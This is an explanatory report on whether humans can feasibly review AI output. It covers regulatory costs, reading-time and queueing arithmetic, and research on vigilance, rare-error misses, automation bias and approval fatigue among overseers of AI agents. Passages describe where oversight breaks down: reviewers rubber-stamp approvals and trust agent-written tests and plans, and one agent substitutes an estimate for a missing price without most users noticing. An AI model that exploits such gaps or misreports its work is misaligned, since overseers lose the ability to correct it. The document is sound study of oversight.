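The plan doesn't make testing cheaper, and someone still has to notice when the model becomes less accurate. Hospitals may get more work, since cheaper updates are likely to be more frequent. Each update can also make users' experience with the model out of date, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release, which don't need a new assessment for changes the provider set out in the first one.

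### Developers of the largest models

Three American states have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

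New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, says companies must report incidents within 72 hours. A company that operates in both states will probably organise its work around the shorter deadline, which means having people available at weekends who can decide whether an event counts as a reportable incident.

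Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Each year, California and New York rely much more on developers' own accounts of what they have done.

The cost of these duties depends on the number of models, incidents and audits, and hardly at all on how many people use a chatbot. Even a $1 million audit would cost a company above the threshold at most 0.2% of its revenue. But the laws mainly cover catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report that its chatbot gave a million customers the wrong advice about refunds.

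### Estimates of the cost of compliance

The best-known estimate for the EU predates the final version of the AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of meeting five requirements from a 2020 Commission policy paper. They assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. For each requirement, they listed the necessary activities, took the time for each activity from standard tables used by the German statistical office, and multiplied it by €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff, software and outside services, and checked the results with companies and experts in workshops.

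| Requirement | Estimated cost per system per year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the cost of developing the system. Renda and colleagues estimated that by 2025 the extra cost would be around 36% lower, partly because companies would do some of this work without a law.

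The figure for human oversight consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working year (200 hours), €500 for software and €864 for 27 hours of other work. In 200 hours, the data scientist could read 6,000 outputs at two minutes each. The estimate is the same for a system that produces six million outputs a year, so it includes oversight only in the fixed cost, F, with nothing for checks that grow with use. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that oversight was hard to price, because nobody yet knew what kind would count as meaningful.

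They also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the rules. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. After the set-up, a company with one AI product would pay about €101,000 a year in total. If ten products shared the same procedures, the total would be about €36,000 a year for each product.

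The dispute began when the Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank within ITIF, used the study's numbers to estimate what the Act would cost Europe. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, responded after the press reported that the law could cost the European economy $36 billion. That figure probably comes from the study's highest projections for the EU, which add up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025, or about $37 billion at the study's exchange rate. Those projections assume that every AI system has to comply. If only 10% are high-risk, as the study assumed for its main estimate, the total falls to €3.1 billion. Subtracting 36% for work that companies would do anyway leaves about €2 billion.

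Even the smaller sum is unreliable, because the study estimated the number of systems by dividing total AI spending by €170,000. A single €17 million system therefore counts as a hundred systems, each with its own data scientist and documents.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller's report for the Center included it. Commission staff called that misleading, since most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Commission's assessment left out some costs that its supporting study had counted, and think the Center overlooked the difference.

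The choice matters most for small companies. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, warned that the cost could reduce the profits of a company with a turnover of €10 million by 40%, or €400,000. That amount matches the top of the range for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for one year. From the second year on, maintenance alone would take about 7% of the same profits. The 2026 amendment also lets most small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system.

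Newer estimates are scarce. In October 2026 a Korean news article, 송 (2026), *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, still gave the cost as about €29,300 per system per year, the 2021 figure. That figure has no separate entry for post-market monitoring or incident reports, so the cost of these two duties, which are among the Act's main recurring ones, is unclear. A UK government assessment of one option for regulating AI in Britain put the one-off costs at £2.7 million and the continuing costs at £23.7 million a year. The yearly figure includes lost profits as well as compliance, so it reveals little about the cost of any single system, but it suggests that the long-term expense lies in the recurring work. Another UK government report notes that compliance costs alone leave out effects such as higher prices and greater public trust.

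### Whether any law requires full review

None of these laws requires a person to review every output of every system it covers. The FDA's plans require tests on chosen data, and the state laws require frameworks, reports and audits. The EU's Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting, though ITIF's summary of the EU proposal used the phrase "subject to human oversight at all times", which could sound like full review. Renda and colleagues give examples of what the Commission had in mind. A person might approve each refusal of social benefits before it takes effect, or review a refused credit card application only afterwards. A driverless car might just need a stop button.

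The Act comes closest to requiring full human review for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If a camera compares 100,000 faces with a watchlist and reports 40 matches, people have to check at most 40 results. Nobody has to look for people the system missed. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

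European data-protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. An organisation can respond by having a person take part in every such decision, or it can rely on one of the exceptions and offer human review to those who ask for it.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so having someone click "approve" on every output may not satisfy it, especially since reviewers who work that way tend to miss errors. Having someone with the authority to stop the system review a well-designed sample might satisfy it better. No court has decided how much oversight is enough, because the duty does not yet apply.

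A deployer could still have to review every output if the provider's instructions require it, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow those instructions. The software company might require a person to confirm every ranking, since this costs the company nothing and gives it a defence if something goes wrong. The supermarket chain would have to comply, though it could choose who confirms the rankings. At two minutes per application, reviewing 500,000 applications a year would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight person-years.

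## When reading everything becomes impossible

Eight person-years of checking is expensive, but a large supermarket chain could pay for it. Having people read all of the government department's billion documents would take about 2,000 times as much work.

### The billion documents

Suppose each document has 500 words, about one page. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. The number of hours it takes to read a collection is

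T = NL / (60v),

where N is the number of documents, L is the number of words in each, and v is the reading speed in words a minute. One document takes 2.1 minutes, so a person who does nothing else gets through about 57,000 in a person-year. A billion documents take about 35 million hours, or 17,500 person-years. At $40 an hour, including overheads, that costs $1.4 billion, or $1.40 a document.

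The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hours (millions) | Person-years | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words each, 238 words a minute | 35.0 | 17,500 | $1.4 billion |
| 100 words each | 7.0 | 3,500 | $280 million |
| 5,000 words each | 350 | 175,000 | $14 billion |
| 175 words a minute | 47.6 | 23,800 | $1.9 billion |
| 300 words a minute | 27.8 | 13,900 | $1.1 billion |
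| Skimming at 450 words a minute | 18.5 | 9,300 | $740 million |
| Scanning at 650 words a minute | 12.8 | 6,400 | $510 million |

Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so choosing faster readers doesn't help much. The speeds for skimming and scanning are older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver and may be too high. Carver also put normal reading at 300 words a minute, well above Brysbaert's average, and Brysbaert found no evidence that people have separate reading speeds, except that scanning a text differs from reading it. Above 1,000 words a minute, readers lose much of the meaning. Scanning for particular words can show that a letter mentions a bridge, but not whether an AI system understood what the letter said about it.

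The estimate of 35 million hours is probably too low, because it covers only reading. If a reviewer also spends one minute comparing each document with what the AI recorded about it, the total rises to about 52 million hours. Older people and people reading in a second language also read more slowly.

### A test for full review

Full review is infeasible if it costs more than the task is worth, would finish too late for the answer to be useful, or needs more qualified people than exist. The collection size at which this happens depends on the case. Suppose the department has a team of ten, each document has 500 words, and an hour of work costs $40. The report is worth $1 million to the department, which needs it within three months, or 500 working hours. Only 30 people, including the ten, have the necessary language skills and security clearance.

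The team runs out of time before it runs out of money. Ten people working 500 hours each can read 142,800 documents by the deadline. If the department hires the other 20 qualified people, the team can read 428,400 by then, but there is nobody else to hire. The cost passes $1 million at about 714,000 documents. Hiring can't raise this limit, because a larger team finishes sooner but works the same total number of hours. Without a deadline, the original ten would reach it after 15 months.

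Different assumptions would change these limits and perhaps their order. If only two available people could read the language, the department could read at most 28,560 documents in three months. But a billion documents is 1,400 times the largest of these limits, so the assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the answer. Even if the report were worth $1.4 billion, the department would need 70,000 qualified readers to finish in three months.

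Comparing the cost of full review with the full value of the task also makes review look more worthwhile than it is, because checking adds only part of that value. If the report is already 90% likely to be right and checking would raise that to 95%, checking is worth only about $50,000, assuming a wrong report is worth nothing. That would pay for reading about 36,000 documents.

### When the items keep arriving

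A chatbot produces new replies all the time, so its reviewers never reach the end of the pile. They can keep up only if

λh < R,

where λ is the number of items that arrive per hour, h is the average number of hours needed to review one, and R is the number of reviewers at work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard model from queueing theory to apply this condition to people who review AI output. If work arrives as fast as the team can do it, or faster, waiting times grow without limit.

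Ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each reply can handle 300 an hour. If a chatbot sends 330 an hour while they work, the backlog grows by 30 replies an hour and reaches 60,000 after 2,000 working hours. The team would need five weeks to clear it, even if no new replies came in. If the chatbot sends 330 replies an hour around the clock all year, keeping up takes about 48 full-time reviewers, because each works only 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours.

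Having just enough reviewers isn't sufficient either, because work arrives unevenly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait before someone starts on an item is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + u²)/2 × h/R,

where ρ = λh/R is the share of the team's time that the work takes up, and u is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. The model treats the team as a single, very fast reviewer. With ten reviewers, two minutes per reply and u = 1, the average wait is just under two minutes when the team is 90% busy and about 20 minutes when it is 99% busy.

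Missed errors add to the load. If one reply in 20 comes back as a complaint that takes 20 minutes to sort out, the average reply takes three minutes of human time instead of two, and the ten reviewers can handle only 200 an hour. The complaints also make the work less even, which raises u and lengthens the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its drafts and repairing its errors takes less human time than doing the work by hand. In this example, AI would add to the load of a team that can write a reply in two and a half minutes.

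A team that can't keep up may not have a visible backlog, because its members can check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, since each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the same problem for code written by AI agents. It argues, without measurements, that once agents produce code much faster than people can understand it, reviewers keep approving changes but rely on signs such as passed automated tests. More tests give reviewers more signs to rely on but no more time to read the code. The paper identifies a weakness in using the backlog to judge whether review is working, since a short queue can mean either that reviewers are keeping up or that they have stopped reading.

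The US National Vulnerability Database, which lists known security flaws in software, had a publicly visible backlog. Analysts at NIST used to add details to every entry, such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It took most of the backlog off its schedule and now gives priority to the flaws that could do the most widespread damage. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

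A sudden surge can overwhelm a team that normally keeps up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers an incident in which automated reviewers at Anthropic flag 5,000 records of agents' work. People there review about 50 such records a week, so at their usual pace they would need almost two years. They could work faster in an emergency, but to finish within a week they would have to work 100 times as fast.

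More automation could also make supervision easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They expect automated researchers to widen the gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions to review per hour. But AI could also make fewer errors than people, free researchers' time for checking, and leave detailed logs that make its work easier to audit than a person's. Fewer errors would reduce the rework in the queue, and the freed time would add reviewers. Detailed logs help someone investigating a particular problem, but they increase h for anyone who tries to read everything.

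### Collections that are already too large

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their decisions to remove or restrict content, and to send each explanation to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database received 3,804,771,378 explanations from 367 platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. The platforms reported that 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, were fully automated.

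Reading six months of statements at one minute each would take about 63 million hours, so keeping up would take about 64,000 people working full time. A contract agent cost the Commission an average of €126,839 in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). At that rate, reading those statements would cost about €4 billion. The Commission spent €46 million on all its work under the Act in 2025, and had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on the tasks it funds with fees from the largest platforms. If those staff had only read statements, they would have read about 0.2% of them.

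The law doesn't require the Commission to read every statement, and the statements are less varied than their total suggests. According to the data page *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a few marketplaces account for most of the volume, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Someone who studies how platforms treat political speech can leave those out. But even if 90% of the statements were irrelevant, the rest would take more than 3,000 person-years to read. Judging whether a decision was right would take longer, because the reviewer would also have to look at the content the platform removed.

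AI companies' internal use of agents produces collections this large. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's published figures that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Reading 50 million transcripts a week at two minutes each would take about 42,000 people working full time, and many transcripts probably take much longer to read.

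A single project can also produce too much to read. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on only by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much. Reading just the messages, at a minute each, would take more than 22 person-years.

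At three-quarters of a word per token, the agents wrote about 1.1 billion words an hour, so keeping up with them would have taken almost 78,000 people reading without a break. Paying people $40 an hour to read the whole record would cost about $270 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars. Reading the record would therefore cost dozens of times as much as producing it, whereas reading a text has nearly always been much cheaper than writing it.

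Nobody had to read the record of about 100 billion words to find out whether the proof was correct. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it. As Quanta Magazine explains, people must still check that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. To do that, they need to read only the statement and its definitions.

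### What it takes to check an answer

A finished proof contains everything needed to check it, so the failed attempts don't matter, but the evidence for a report on a document collection is in the documents themselves. How many of them someone has to read to check the report depends on the kind of claim it makes. Suppose the department's billion documents are letters from the public.

| Claim in the report | What a person has to read | Time at 2.1 minutes each |
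|---|---|---|
| "A letter of 3 May reports a gas leak" | That letter | 2 minutes |
| "Most letters are complaints" | A random sample of, say, 400 letters | 14 hours |
| "No letter reports a death" | Potentially every letter | 35 million hours |

The claim about the gas leak is quick to check only if the report identifies the letter. Otherwise someone has to find it first. Confirming that no letter reports a death takes a lot of work, but anyone who knows of a single letter that does can quickly refute the claim. The department may learn of the mistake from a journalist or a bereaved family who happens to know of such a letter.

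The fluid equations posed a similar choice. As Smithsonian Magazine explains, mathematicians could settle the question by finding one case in which the equations break down or by proving that they never do. A general argument can cover the infinitely many cases such a proof would have had to cover, and Lean could have checked it too. Letters from the public follow no such laws, so nobody can work out what an unread letter contains from the ones they have read.

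Many claims that look simple include a claim about all the documents. "The earliest complaint dates from March 2019" means that one letter has that date and no complaint is older. If the dates are in a reliable index, a computer can sort them in moments. "412 letters mention the bridge" is harder to check. If the report lists the 412 letters, a person can confirm in about 14 hours that each mentions the bridge, but this won't show whether the AI missed any others.

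A computer can settle some claims of this kind by exact search. It can confirm, for instance, that no letter contains the word "asbestos", but the same search would miss letters in which someone misspelled the word or wrote about "the grey stuff around the pipes". The department can also use a large enough sample to support a weaker claim, such as "fewer than one letter in 10,000 reports a death". In a collection of a billion letters, though, almost 100,000 could still report one.

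The Navier–Stokes project also produced a claim that Lean can't check. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. Checking this for the agents could mean going through the whole record, although searching the files and web pages they opened would narrow the task. Even a complete search would not show whether the pair's use of OpenAI's products had helped train the model. OpenAI considers this unlikely but says it can't rule it out.

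The department can make its ten-page report easier to check by requiring a reference for every statement about an individual letter. An official could look up 100 of these references in three and a half hours, but could not learn from them what the report leaves out.

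## What human reviewers miss at high volume

The calculations so far assume that reviewers notice the errors in what they read. Experiments since the 1940s, first on radar operators and later on baggage screeners, pilots and users of AI, suggest that people often don't. Hiring more reviewers leaves each of them less to read, but it doesn't make the errors easier to see. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies, 1,000 of them wrong, and reviewers read them all but miss 30% of the wrong ones. Then 300 wrong replies get through, whether ten people share the reading or a hundred.

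### Attention falls over time

In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job called the Clock Test. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. Participants reported whenever the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps.

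The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people's accuracy on an easy detection task fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, with at least half of the decline coming in the first 15 minutes.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a skip from a normal step, or they may see skips as well as before but want to be surer before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that people may stop paying attention for a while. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that in the most recent studies of this question, only greater caution about reporting and lapses of attention reliably accounted for the decline. If that holds for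 reviewers of AI output, they had doubts about some of the errors they let through late in a shift.

The Clock Test differs from most AI review because the pointer's skip is over in a moment, whereas a chatbot's reply stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it. The National Academies also describe experiments in which people watched six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed some signals throughout. Reading varied text for its meaning may therefore tire reviewers' attention less than watching a pointer does. Checking thousands of nearly identical one-line records is probably closer to the Clock Test, especially at speed, since performance tends to decline more steeply when items arrive faster.

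### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss things that stay in view if those things are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. A radiologist may therefore look at hundreds of normal scans between cancers.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to test whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants searched a long series of images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner. Another is that they get used to answering "no target"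 and do so before they have finished looking.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity probably doesn't explain all of these misses, because some tumours and weapons are hard to see however often they appear.

For AI review, the effect means that reviewers become less reliable as the system improves. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 replies from each of two chatbots. The first gets half its replies wrong, and reviewers miss 5% of those errors, or 250. The second gets 1% wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of those errors, or 20. Customers are much better off with the second chatbot, but its reviewers have to read 10,000 replies to catch 80 errors.

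Having a second person read everything works well if misses are random. In a simple search for a letter T among Ls, people miss 5–10% of the targets. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites a finding that these misses are largely random, so missing a T once hardly changes the chance of missing it again in the same picture. If the chatbot's reviewers missed errors at random, a second reading would cut the 300 missed errors to 90 and double the cost.

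Reviewers of AI output may tend to miss the same errors. For example, a fluent reply that applies a refund rule abolished last month could convince every reviewer who hasn't heard of the change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 wrong replies would fool anyone on the team, and each reader misses one in eight of the other 800. One reading then leaves 300 errors, a second leaves about 213, and further readings can't bring the total below 200. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error, as lawyers who sort documents for lawsuits often do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that even for simple searches, experiments conflict on whether adding a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

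### People follow the machine's suggestion

A reviewer of AI output usually sees the system's answer before forming a view of the case, which makes independent judgment harder. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a controlled test of how far people defer to a computer. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. During the session they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

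Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though the correct information was on the screen. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong recommendations, and only one followed none.

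These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, people can know that a system makes mistakes, and even overestimate how many, and still not check it when it matters.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped them with the 88 events it got right. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on about 20 events instead of 12, the benefit would have disappeared. Following such an aid is a reasonable policy for someone who just wants the job done, but a bad one for a reviewer, whose purpose is to catch the aid's failures.

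Professionals made the same kind of mistake in a related study. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco who received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other ways to tell whether an engine was burning, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

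### Approval becomes routine

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users answer so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. All three of the problems described so far can contribute, because the requests go on all day, few of them are harmful, and each comes with the agent's suggestion to approve it. If an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about once a week.

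Most requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take. Reviewers' attention may be slipping if they decide faster over time while approving just as often, or if they spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones.

The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers can treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever plans sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which are harder to check properly. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

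One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle how much people will improve with experience.

Experienced users have already developed ways of coping. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used coding agents every day. The developers put effort into instructing an agent and agreeing a plan with it, but they rarely watched it work. Afterwards, they relied on four shortcuts when reviewing the result:

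- They took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Some of these shortcuts are sensible. A good test can find faults that a careful reader would overlook, and one developer argued that people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But the agent sometimes writes the tests too, and reviewers can't tell from a plan where the agent departed from it.

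Reading every line did not guarantee a thorough review either. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. Being so new to Go, the developer could judge little more than whether the code looked right.

The interviews record what developers say they do, not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check than long ones.

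### Reviewers lose practice

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person supervising it gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. But the supervisor still has to handle the rare, difficult cases that the machine can't, which require the most skill. A supervisor who used to do the job by hand can rely on that experience for a while, but a successor may never have done it by hand.

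Developers who work with agents report something similar. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted only to change a font size, but spent a long time working out how the code worked because an agent had written it. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. When an agent fixes a fault, the developer often has to review the whole piece of code again, because the agent may have changed other parts.

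At a company with a chatbot, the quality of review can fall even if the number of reviewers and the time per reply stay the same. Staff who once answered customers themselves know which rules cause trouble. After ten years with the chatbot, the company may have nobody left who has ever written a reply, and hiring more reviewers without that experience would not replace the lost knowledge.

### Three studies of checking an agent

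The evidence from radar, baggage and flight simulators is indirect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could follow its work through a log of its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust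 it anyway.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text gave the answer with links to the evidence, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants then judged whether the answer was right.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
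|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The comparison between designs is rough because each was tested on its own three tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable series of steps can still contain a misread price, and the flowchart, which emphasized the steps most, had the worst results.

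For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

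Participants were barely more accurate with the new interface, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly compared with 35 with the old. The paper's figures imply that both extra correct judgments were about right answers, and that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They were more confident in those misses with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old.

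The ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The interface showed a green tick whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. Participants who relied on the ticks were therefore relying on the agent's account of its work, much as the students in the flight simulator relied on the aid.

These participants also worked under better conditions than most reviewers. They knew they were being tested, half the answers they saw were wrong, and they had about five minutes for each. A reviewer with two minutes per reply and one error in every 1,000 replies would probably do worse.

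### When people and AI do better together

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, covers 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people working without AI, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

A person who corrected only the AI's mistakes could never make the result worse, so the losses mean that people also overruled the AI when it was right, or took its advice when their own judgment was better. Combining people and AI tended to improve results when people alone were better at the task than the AI alone. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

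Reviewing an output means deciding whether to change it, and the companies most eager to automate a task often have AI that already does it as well as their staff. In such a company, a reviewer who can change any output may introduce as many errors as they remove. However, the average covers a wide range of tasks and designs, so it can't show whether review will help in a particular case. A company could find out by comparing the accuracy of the AI's output before and after review on cases with known answers.

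### How far the remedies help

Mitchell and colleagues still support human review despite these problems. They propose breaks, rotation between tasks, training, better interfaces and fewer requests for approval, and think organisations should combine several of these. Their paper draws on earlier research but doesn't test the remedies on people who supervise agents, and the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

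**Breaks** are the best-supported remedy. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Half-hour breaks would double the number of reviewers a company needs unless they did other work in between, which is the argument for rotation. The short interruptions would take up only about a tenth of the time. Extra staff can help with fatigue if the company uses them to shorten each person's stretch of reviewing, but breaks don't change how rare errors are.

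**Training** helps if it consists of practice. Warnings seem to do little, since the students in the flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong. Klein and Feltmate report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, whereas telling them how well they were doing reduced the decline in their performance. A chatbot's reviewers can get such feedback only if someone knows the correct answers, and nobody may know them. The National Academies describe an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task so automatic that performance no longer fell over the session. In other experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals did better even when signals later became rare. Both findings come from simple signals, and errors in written text are much more varied.

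Extra targets can offset the effect of rarity. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people after each trial whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

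Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials when the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets of the same kind. If a company planted wrong prices among its chatbot's replies, its reviewers might get better at catching wrong prices but not invented refund rules. A company can also use planted errors to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

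Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned a larger reward than others, although rarity influenced their searches more than reward did.

**Better interfaces** have less evidence behind them. The one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built may save time, but it didn't help people catch more errors and made them more confident in their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but not enough. A design that asks reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's might work better, but it takes longer for every item.

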